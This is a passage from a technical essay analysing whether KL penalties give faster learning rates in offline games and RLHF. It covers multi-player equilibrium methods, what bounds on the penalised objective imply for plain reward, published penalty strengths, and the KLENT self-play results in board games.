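1/β + log(1/p_min) ≤ 1/(4H²),

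where p_min is the smallest non-zero probability that either reference policy gives to any action. If a reference policy ever randomises between two actions, p_min is at most ½ and the logarithm is at least 0.69. The right-hand side is never more than 0.25, so the condition fails. If the reference policies never randomise, any other policy has an infinite penalty and there is nothing to learn. As stated in May 2026, the theorem therefore covers no game in which learning matters.

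The condition comes from a proof step that compares the probabilities of whole trajectories under the learned and equilibrium policies. Their ratio can grow at every step, and the proof requires it to stay below e. The logarithm enters through the opponent's KL penalties, which count towards the player's value. SOMG keeps these penalties bounded, and a similar argument might remove the logarithm here. Even then, β would have to be at least 4H², which is 400 for ten steps. At that strength, the equilibrium policies would change the reference probabilities by only about 3% at each step. The fast rate is plausible for offline games with many steps, but no usable theorem establishes it yet.

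### More than two players

In a general-sum game, each of m players has its own reward function, and one player's gain need not be another's loss. Skew-symmetry no longer holds, but *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* still proves a 1/n rate for one-step games. Its method, GANE (General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium), fits each player's rewards by least squares and returns a regularised Nash equilibrium of the fitted game. The loss is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone, which generalises the duality gap.

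The proof splits each player's possible gain into two errors, one in the learner's estimate of the value of the player's best response and one in its estimate of the value of the policy it returned. To first order, both errors equal the average reward error under the learned policies, but with opposite signs, so they cancel. This works because the players act independently and each learned policy is already a best response in the fitted game. The remainder is at most e²/(2β), where e is now the largest error in the average reward of any of the player's actions against the learned opponents.

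This is the single-agent bound again, because each player faces an ordinary bandit once the opponents' policies are fixed. The fast rate therefore does not come from skew-symmetry, which the zero-sum proof uses to replace errors against the learned opponent with errors against the equilibrium opponent. GANE needs another way to relate errors against learned opponents to the data.

### Coverage anchored to the reference

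*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) proposes the coverage condition that GANE uses. The data must cover the combinations of actions that arise when one player follows any policy and all the others follow their reference policies. C_uni is now the largest ratio between the probability of a combination under such policies and its probability in the data.

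Chen and Zhang object that checking the usual form of unilateral coverage requires knowing the equilibrium the learner is trying to find. The new condition uses the reference policies, which are known, so developers can check it before training if they also know, or can estimate, how often each combination of actions occurs in the data. Both conditions are much weaker than covering every combination. With five players and ten actions each, covering every combination requires a coefficient of at least 100,000, while a suitable dataset can achieve unilateral coverage with a coefficient of 50.

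The price is an exponential factor. Under the ratio bound, a learned policy makes any action at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference does, so m − 1 opponents together can raise the probability of a combination by a factor of e^((m−1)/β). GANE's stated bound rounds m − 1 up to m, giving a total loss of order

(m/β) · e^(m/β) · C_uni · log M / n.

The table shows the factor e^((m−1)/β), which is all the proof needs.

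| Players | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 55 | 3,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | 8,100 | 7 × 10⁷ | 10³⁹ |

Even with two players, the exponential bound is much larger than the zero-sum one when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.1, (1/β)·e^(1/β) is about 220,000, while 1/β + 1/β³ is 1,010.

The exponential factor allows for the worst case, in which the opponents' policies move as far from the reference as the penalty permits, but they may hardly move at all. In the cyclic example with a uniform reference, the equilibrium is the reference itself at every β, so the data cover deviations from both equally well. The factor at β = 0.05 is still about 5 × 10⁸. Including it gives a developer a guarantee that can be checked in advance, but a particular game may need far less data.

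A more basic problem for language models is that C_uni is at least the number of actions a player has, as adding up the required probabilities over that player's actions shows. If the actions are ten-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, C_uni is at least 10⁵⁰. D² avoids this problem by accounting for what can be learned about one response from similar ones. GANE's proof would also work with D², because it uses coverage only to bound an average squared error.

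### Correlated play

GANE assumes that the learner can compute a Nash equilibrium exactly. For general-sum games without a penalty, this problem is PPAD-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of other problems that have no known efficient algorithm. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is strong enough that β exceeds (m − 1)/2, repeated best responses converge to a unique equilibrium, because each round shrinks any difference between two sets of policies. The factor e^((m−1)/β) is then below e², or about 7.4. Computation is therefore mainly a problem for weaker penalties, where GANE's guarantee is also worse.

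A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium, and many earlier online algorithms computed one. It is a joint distribution over actions in which no player can gain by deciding, before seeing its assigned action, to ignore the assignment and follow another policy. The players' actions may be correlated, as when a traffic light lets one of two drivers go and makes the other wait. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

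The same paper's second method, GAMD (General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent), finds such a distribution by simulating repeated play of the fitted game. In each iteration, every player moves its policy part of the way towards its best response. The method returns an even mixture of the policies from all T iterations. The mixture is correlated because all the players use their policies from the same iteration. Its loss is at most of order

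m·log T/(βT) + m·√(e^(m/β)·C_uni·log M/n).

The second term dominates after about √n iterations, which is only 100 when n = 10,000. But this term falls as 1/√n because the first-order errors no longer cancel.

Suppose the traffic light lets each driver go half of the time while the other waits. The combination in which the first driver goes and the second waits then occurs half of the time. If each driver instead chose independently, still going half of the time, it would occur a quarter of the time. If the learner overrates the first driver's reward for this combination by 0.1, the average error is 0.05 under the light and 0.025 under independent choices. Subtracting one from the other leaves 0.025, which is proportional to the learner's error rather than to its square.

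The paper attributes the slow rate to correlation, but correlation explains only why GAMD's proof gives this rate. No lower bound shows that coarse correlated equilibria need more data, and GANE's result implies that they do not. GANE returns independent policies, so a player's possible gain from deviating is the same under both definitions of equilibrium. GANE therefore finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium at the 1/n rate. It remains open whether an efficient algorithm can match this rate when the penalty is too weak for repeated best responses to converge.

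### Games with a potential

Some general-sum games have a structure that makes Nash equilibria easier to find. In a potential game, when one player alone changes its policy, its payoff changes by the same amount as the potential, a single function of all the players' policies. A team whose members share one reward is a simple example. In an α-potential game, the changes in payoff and potential may differ by up to α. Policies that maximise the potential then form an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than 2α by deviating.

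Chen and Zhang give two methods for one-step games of this kind. ROPE (Regularized Offline Potential Equilibrium) fits the rewards and computes an exact equilibrium of the fitted game, just as GANE does. Its bound does not contain α and is the same as GANE's except for the slightly smaller factor e^((m−1)/β). The potential is therefore useful for computing the equilibrium but does not improve the statistical rate.

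OPMD (Offline Potential Mirror Descent) does this computation by self-play. Each update moves every player's policy a fixed fraction of the way towards its best response, on a logarithmic scale. Before the process settles, the policies are not best responses, so the first-order errors do not cancel exactly. But the updates raise the potential, apart from an error due to α, and the potential cannot rise indefinitely. Most updates must therefore be small, and a small update means that a policy is already close to its best response. If the learner picks one of the T iterations at random and returns its policies, their expected total loss is at most of order

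m^1.5/√T + mα + (m/β)·e^((m−1)/β)·C_uni·log M/n.

The learner again needs about n² iterations to achieve the 1/n rate. More data and computation do not reduce the term mα. With five players and α = 0.02, this term is 0.1, so the fast rate brings little further improvement once the statistical error is well below 0.1. Every finite game is an α-potential game if α is large enough, but rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is vacuous when α is close to 1.

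## What a faster rate on the penalised objective is worth

Every fast rate in the preceding sections bounds the loss in J, the expected reward minus the penalty. A developer who mainly wants high reward needs to know what such a bound implies about reward alone. From here on, rewards lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

### From the penalised objective back to reward

Let a* be the best response to a prompt and r* its reward. The highest possible value of J is β·log E_ref[exp(r/β)]. Every term in that average is positive, so dropping all of them except the one for a* gives a lower bound:

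max J ≥ β·log( π_ref(a*)·exp(r*/β) ) = r* − β·L, with L = log(1/π_ref(a*)).

A policy's expected reward is never lower than its value on J, because the penalty is never negative. If a learned policy's loss on J is at most ε₁, its expected reward is therefore within βL + ε₁ of the maximum. In the three-answer example, the reference gives the best answer a probability of 0.05, so L is 3.0. At β = 0.1, the bound on the Gibbs policy's shortfall from the best reward is 0.30, and the actual shortfall is 0.04. At β = 0.5, the bound is 1.5, which is more than the whole range of rewards, and the actual shortfall is 0.52.

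To come within ε of the maximum reward, a learner can allow ε/2 for each term by setting β = ε/(2L) and ε₁ = ε/2. The fast rate 1/(βε₁) then becomes 4L/ε², which is the slow rate, as with a uniform reference. A better proof could remove the factor 4L but could not improve the dependence on 1/ε², because the 1/ε² lower bound for plain reward applies to every learner, including one that trains with a penalty.

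The same thing happens to regret. Over T rounds with K actions, ordinary regret is at most the regret on J, which is of order K·log²T/β, plus βLT for the difference between the objectives. The sum is smallest when β is about log T·√(K/(LT)), which makes it of order log T·√(KLT). Apart from L and the logarithm, this β is √(K/T), and Ji and colleagues proved that below that strength regret on J itself grows as √(KT). To keep ordinary regret low in the worst case, a learner therefore has to weaken the penalty almost to the point where its statistical advantage ends.

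The conversion is too pessimistic when one response is clearly the best. If every other response earns at least Δ less, the Gibbs policy gives those responses a total probability of at most exp(L − Δ/β). In the three-answer example, Δ is 0.4, so β = 0.04 brings that probability below 0.001. β therefore needs to shrink only as fast as 1/log(1/ε), and the fast rate carries over to plain reward. But such problems are also easy without a penalty, since standard optimistic algorithms have regret that grows as log T when the gap between the best action and the rest is fixed.

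The bounds also suggest how to choose β when the aim is to maximise reward without the penalty. If no estimated reward is wrong by more than e, the learned policy's reward is within βL + e²/(2β) of the maximum. This bound is smallest at β = e/√(2L), so the best β is proportional to the error in the reward model. At that β the bound equals e·√(2L), which is linear in e, as it is without a penalty.

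An older experiment fits that prediction. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) varied β while training against two reward models. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank. With the 70-billion-parameter one, performance held up much better at small β, as one would expect if that model's errors were smaller.

### Improbable answers

L can be very large for a language model, because any particular long text is improbable. If the reference model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of about 0.6, the whole response has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰, so L is about 50. At β = 0.05, βL is then 2.5. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a guarantee that the reward is within 2.5 of the maximum is useless, because every policy meets it.

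The policy can be that bad. Suppose this one text has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0. At β = 0.05, the Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of the text by e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸, but still produces it only about once in 10¹³ attempts. The text gets more than half the probability only when β is below 1/L = 0.02.

Most tasks have many good responses, and the bound improves if we keep all of them in the average. Let p be the total probability that the reference gives to responses within s of the best reward. The Gibbs policy's reward is then at least r* − s − β·log(1/p). If the reference solves a mathematics problem once in 1,000 attempts, counting correct solutions in any wording, log(1/p) is 6.9. At β = 0.05, the bound guarantees a success rate of 65%, and the exact formula gives more than 99.99%. The amount of reward lost to the penalty depends on how often the starting model already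 succeeds.

### When closeness to the reference is part of the goal

Defenders of the fast rate can reply that J is the real goal, and they are right when the reference has qualities that the reward does not measure, such as fluency, variety or skill at other tasks. J is the goal for a developer who would keep the penalty even if they knew the reward function exactly and had unlimited data. A developer who would then drop it was using it to protect against errors, and should judge the result by reward.

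By this test, ordinary RLHF is a mixed case. The dependence on reward model size in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* suggests that the penalty serves as protection, since a wish to stay near the reference for its own sake would not depend on that size. However, the same experiments link small β to lower scores on some abilities the reward did not measure, including reasoning and mathematics. AlpacaEval scores were highest at the smallest β, but this evidence for a weak penalty is partly circular, because GPT-4 judged that benchmark and also supplied the preferences used to train the reward models.

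The reply is weaker for reasoning models whose answers a rule can check. The rule measures most of what the developer wants, and several developers train without a KL penalty. Others, perhaps for good reasons, replace the reference model every few hundred steps, so closeness to it cannot be their goal.

### Strong penalties leave little to learn

A strong penalty makes the fast rate easier to reach but less useful. The table uses the example of a prompt on which the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

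| β | Success rate of the optimal policy | Loss of the reference policy on J | e^(2/β) | 1/β² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.06 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.15 | 55 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.67 | 5 × 10⁸ | 100 |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 0.88 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 10,000 |

At β = 1, a learner that collects no data and keeps the reference policy loses only 0.06 on J, and even the best policy fails three-quarters of the time. The last column gives the approximate number of ratings each action needs before the fast rate begins. The proven bounds on the data that greedy sampling needs include a factor of e^(2/β), so they are informative mainly in the top two rows, where there is least to gain.

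Wu and colleagues' offline bound for general preferences, rather than rewards, is looser still. It contains the factor (8/β)·(e^(2/β) + 4e^(8/β)/β²), which is about 95,000 at β = 1 and 2 × 10³⁹ at β = 0.1. Optimistic and pessimistic methods avoid the exponential terms. For them, a penalty near 0.1 looks like the best case, because the optimal policy is good while the reference is not, and the fast rate starts early.

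### Published penalty strengths

Published training runs have used values of β from far below that value to well above it. DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write GPU programs over several turns, tried the same value. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used 0.005 in runs where the reward was the model's own confidence. *SuperHF* (2023) tested values from 0 to 0.4 with a learned reward model. The next table shows where these runs fall for a target loss of 0.01, which is one percentage point of success rate when the reward is 0 or 1.

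| Run | β | Reward | Regime at a loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 | Checked answers, 0 or 1 | Slow |
| *Kevin* | 0.001 | Score for generated programs | Slow, if scores are of order 1 |
| *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* | 0.005 | Model's own confidence | Slow, if scores are of order 1 |
| Shah and colleagues, delayed updates | 0.005 | Checked answers | Slow |
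| Shah and colleagues, immediate updates | 0.05 to 1 | Checked answers, 0 or 1 | Fast |
| *SuperHF*, best setting | 0.2 | Learned, averages from −2.9 to −1.9 | Fast, in the reward model's units |

R1's KL penalty is even weaker than the listed value suggests, because of GRPO's reward scaling and the reference resets. If R1-Zero's training had converged in each of its 26 reference periods, the final policy would be optimal for a KL penalty against the original model with β = 0.00004.

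At β = 0.001, the fast rate begins at a loss of about 0.001. On a 500-problem test, one problem changes the score by 0.002, so runs with such a weak penalty would enter the fast regime only at differences too small for that test to detect.

Larger values of β do not make the bounds realistic either. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* studies language models as policies with d known features per response. Its algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs about d²/(β·min{ε, β}) reward observations to reach a loss of ε on J, while an earlier method without the fast rate needs about d²/ε². With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the fast bound at β = 0.1 is 10⁹ observations and the slow one is 10¹⁰. At β = 0.001, the fast bound is 10¹², a hundred times larger than the slow one.

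Developers have trained good open chatbots on fewer than 100,000 samples. The fast bound gives that number at β = 0.1 only if d is about 10. These problems must therefore be far easier than the worst case, and the penalty's effect on the rate is too small to fully explain why.

### The penalty or the pretrained model

Pretraining could instead explain the small data needs that Zhao and colleagues cite as evidence for the penalty. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that traditional reinforcement learning starts from a randomly initialised policy, while RLHF starts from a strong pretrained model.

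*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* shows how much the starting point can matter. With the base model as the reference, the single-policy coverage C is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from that model before a very good one turns up. Popular methods such as PPO and online DPO explore passively, meaning that they only rate what the current policy happens to write. For online DPO, the number of ratings must be at least of order

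min{ C, exp(1/β) },

even if d is small and the target loss is generous.

At β = 0.05, exp(1/β) is about 5 × 10⁸, so C sets the lower bound. The bound is about 20 ratings if good responses make up one in 20 of the base model's outputs, and about a million if they make up one in a million. The requirement differs by a factor of 50,000 even though the penalty and the rate in ε are the same. A stronger penalty lowers exp(1/β), but only because it prevents the policy from making rare responses common.

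In principle, a learner can avoid this need for ratings. SpannerSampling first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and collects ratings only for pairs whose features differ enough from those it has already covered. The number of ratings then depends on d and not on C. In its second phase, it fits a reward function and explores with the Gibbs policy for that function, ignoring estimated rewards in directions where the first phase left too much uncertainty.

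The algorithm instead needs more computation, because it has to draw on the order of C responses to find the useful ones. The paper proves that some extra computation of this kind is unavoidable. In its hard example, a single hidden response earns a high reward, so an algorithm must either draw about C responses from the base model or search a parameter space whose size grows exponentially with d. Even after training, SpannerSampling's final policy takes about C draws to produce each response, because it draws from the base model and rejects most of the results.

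These are worst cases for a simplified class of policies, so they do not measure how much data pretraining saved for Claude or R1. But they show that, at any fixed β, a good base model is enough to explain why little data is needed. Models trained without a KL penalty also improve quickly from a pretrained start, which supports the same conclusion.

### Experiments that vary only the penalty

Runs with the same model and data budget but different values of β give better evidence. In their mathematics experiments, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 250 steps in each run, and lower values of β gave higher accuracy with both stable ways of applying the KL penalty.

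Part of that result follows from the objective. At β = 1, the optimal policy solves a problem only 73% of the time if the base model solves it half the time, so even a learner that optimised the objective perfectly would score badly. At β = 0.05 and β = 0.1, if the base model solves a problem at least 1% of the time, the optimal policy solves it more than 99% of the time. The objective therefore explains little of any difference between those two settings, and slower training is the more likely cause.

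Other runs on checkable tasks show little or no benefit from the penalty. *Kevin* added it because the model had begun to write nonsensical and repetitive text. The reward stopped rising with β = 0.001 but kept rising with β = 0, and *Kevin* stabilised training by limiting the size of the gradients instead. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed the penalty from three training methods for Qwen3-1.7B and found only small changes. Two of the methods became slightly more accurate but wrote longer answers, and the third became slightly less accurate but wrote shorter ones.

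The penalty has raised plain reward in some experiments. In *SuperHF*, the average score in ordinary RLHF was −2.86 without a penalty, −1.85 at β = 0.2 and −2.13 at β = 0.4. The paper attributes the low scores at small β to unstable training. But its other settings came from the best earlier run, which may have favoured the β used in that run. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* found that a penalty with β = 0.005 moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with its own confidence as the reward.

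*Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) limited the divergence from a pretrained policy instead of penalising it. Across ten control domains, performance mostly stayed flat or fell as the limit increased. The exception was a large puzzle task, which needed a higher limit.

These runs don't test the fast rate directly. They report reward or accuracy, while the theory predicts the loss on J. The theory also counts reward observations, which are easy to get once a program or a trained reward model supplies them, whereas the scarce data in RLHF are the human comparisons used to fit the reward model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for example, varies the penalty in runs of 75,000 episodes and plots reward against divergence, but a fixed reward model scores every episode. To measure savings in human data, an experiment would have to vary the number of comparisons as well as β.

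The test would be easier to run with checkable rewards. If the base model solves a prompt with probability p, the highest possible value of J is β·log(1 − p + p·exp(1/β)). Researchers can estimate p by sampling, and the training run already records reward and KL divergence. They could then plot the gap between the highest possible J and the J achieved against the number of rated responses, n, at several values of β, and see whether the gap shrinks as 1/n or 1/√n.

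### Self-play in board games

The largest reported gain in efficiency comes from games. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, presented a method called KLENT at ICML 2026. It learns Animal Shogi, Gardner Chess, 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello by playing against itself, starting from random networks. AlphaZero and its successors choose training moves by searching ahead through possible continuations. KLENT instead estimates the value Q(a) of each move directly and computes its next policy from a formula:

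π′(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + β·log π(a)) / (α + β) ).

Here β weights the penalty on KL divergence from the current policy π, and α weights the entropy bonus. The experiments used β = 0.1 and α = 0.03, with rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Once the policy stops changing, β drops out and the policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), so the only lasting regularisation comes from the entropy term.

Averaged over the five games, KLENT reached a 50% win rate against fixed opponents after 75 million simulator evaluations, while the strongest competing method, Gumbel AlphaZero, needed 300 million. The two learned at about the same speed on Animal Shogi and Gardner Chess, and KLENT learned faster on Go, Hex and Othello. Ota and colleagues link the advantage to the number of legal moves, because search takes a lot of computation when there are many. That explanation fits Go and Hex, which average 42 and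 91 legal moves, but not Othello, which averages 8.

KLENT kept its advantage when every player could search during matches. After 800 million evaluations each, KLENT won an average of 77% of games against the baseline opponent, compared with 54% for Gumbel AlphaZero and 32% for AlphaZero. Most of the lead came from Go and Hex. On 19×19 Go, KLENT's learning was competitive with AlphaZero's, but Ota and colleagues caution that search may still perform better with enough computation.

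The fourfold figure does not measure the benefit of the penalty. Search uses many simulator evaluations per move, so any method without it has a large advantage when evaluations are counted. Removing search is not enough by itself, since PPO and DQN also do without it and were weaker baselines than Gumbel AlphaZero. KLENT's value targets also blend short-term estimates with final results, and using only one or the other hurt performance, especially in Go and Hex.

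The ablations of the two penalties are more informative. Without the entropy term, performance fell in all five games. In Animal Shogi, the win rate rose to 75% and then declined as the policy became almost deterministic. Without the KL term, performance also fell, and in 9×9 Go the policy changed more abruptly between updates. However, the second ablation removes more than a penalty, because with β = 0 the formula no longer uses the policy network and relies on the latest value estimates.

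The accompanying theory concerns stability. For one-step zero-sum games with a known payoff matrix R, the update converges near the equilibrium if α(α + 2β) exceeds a quarter of the squared norm of R. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, the threshold is 1. With β = 1, the policies converged at α = 0.5, which gives 1.25, and oscillated at α = 0.3, which gives 0.69. A second theorem covers turn-based games of limited length. Neither theorem gives the number of observations the learner needs. KLENT therefore supports the older case for KL penalties, that gradual updates make learning more stable, but does not test the 1/ε rate.
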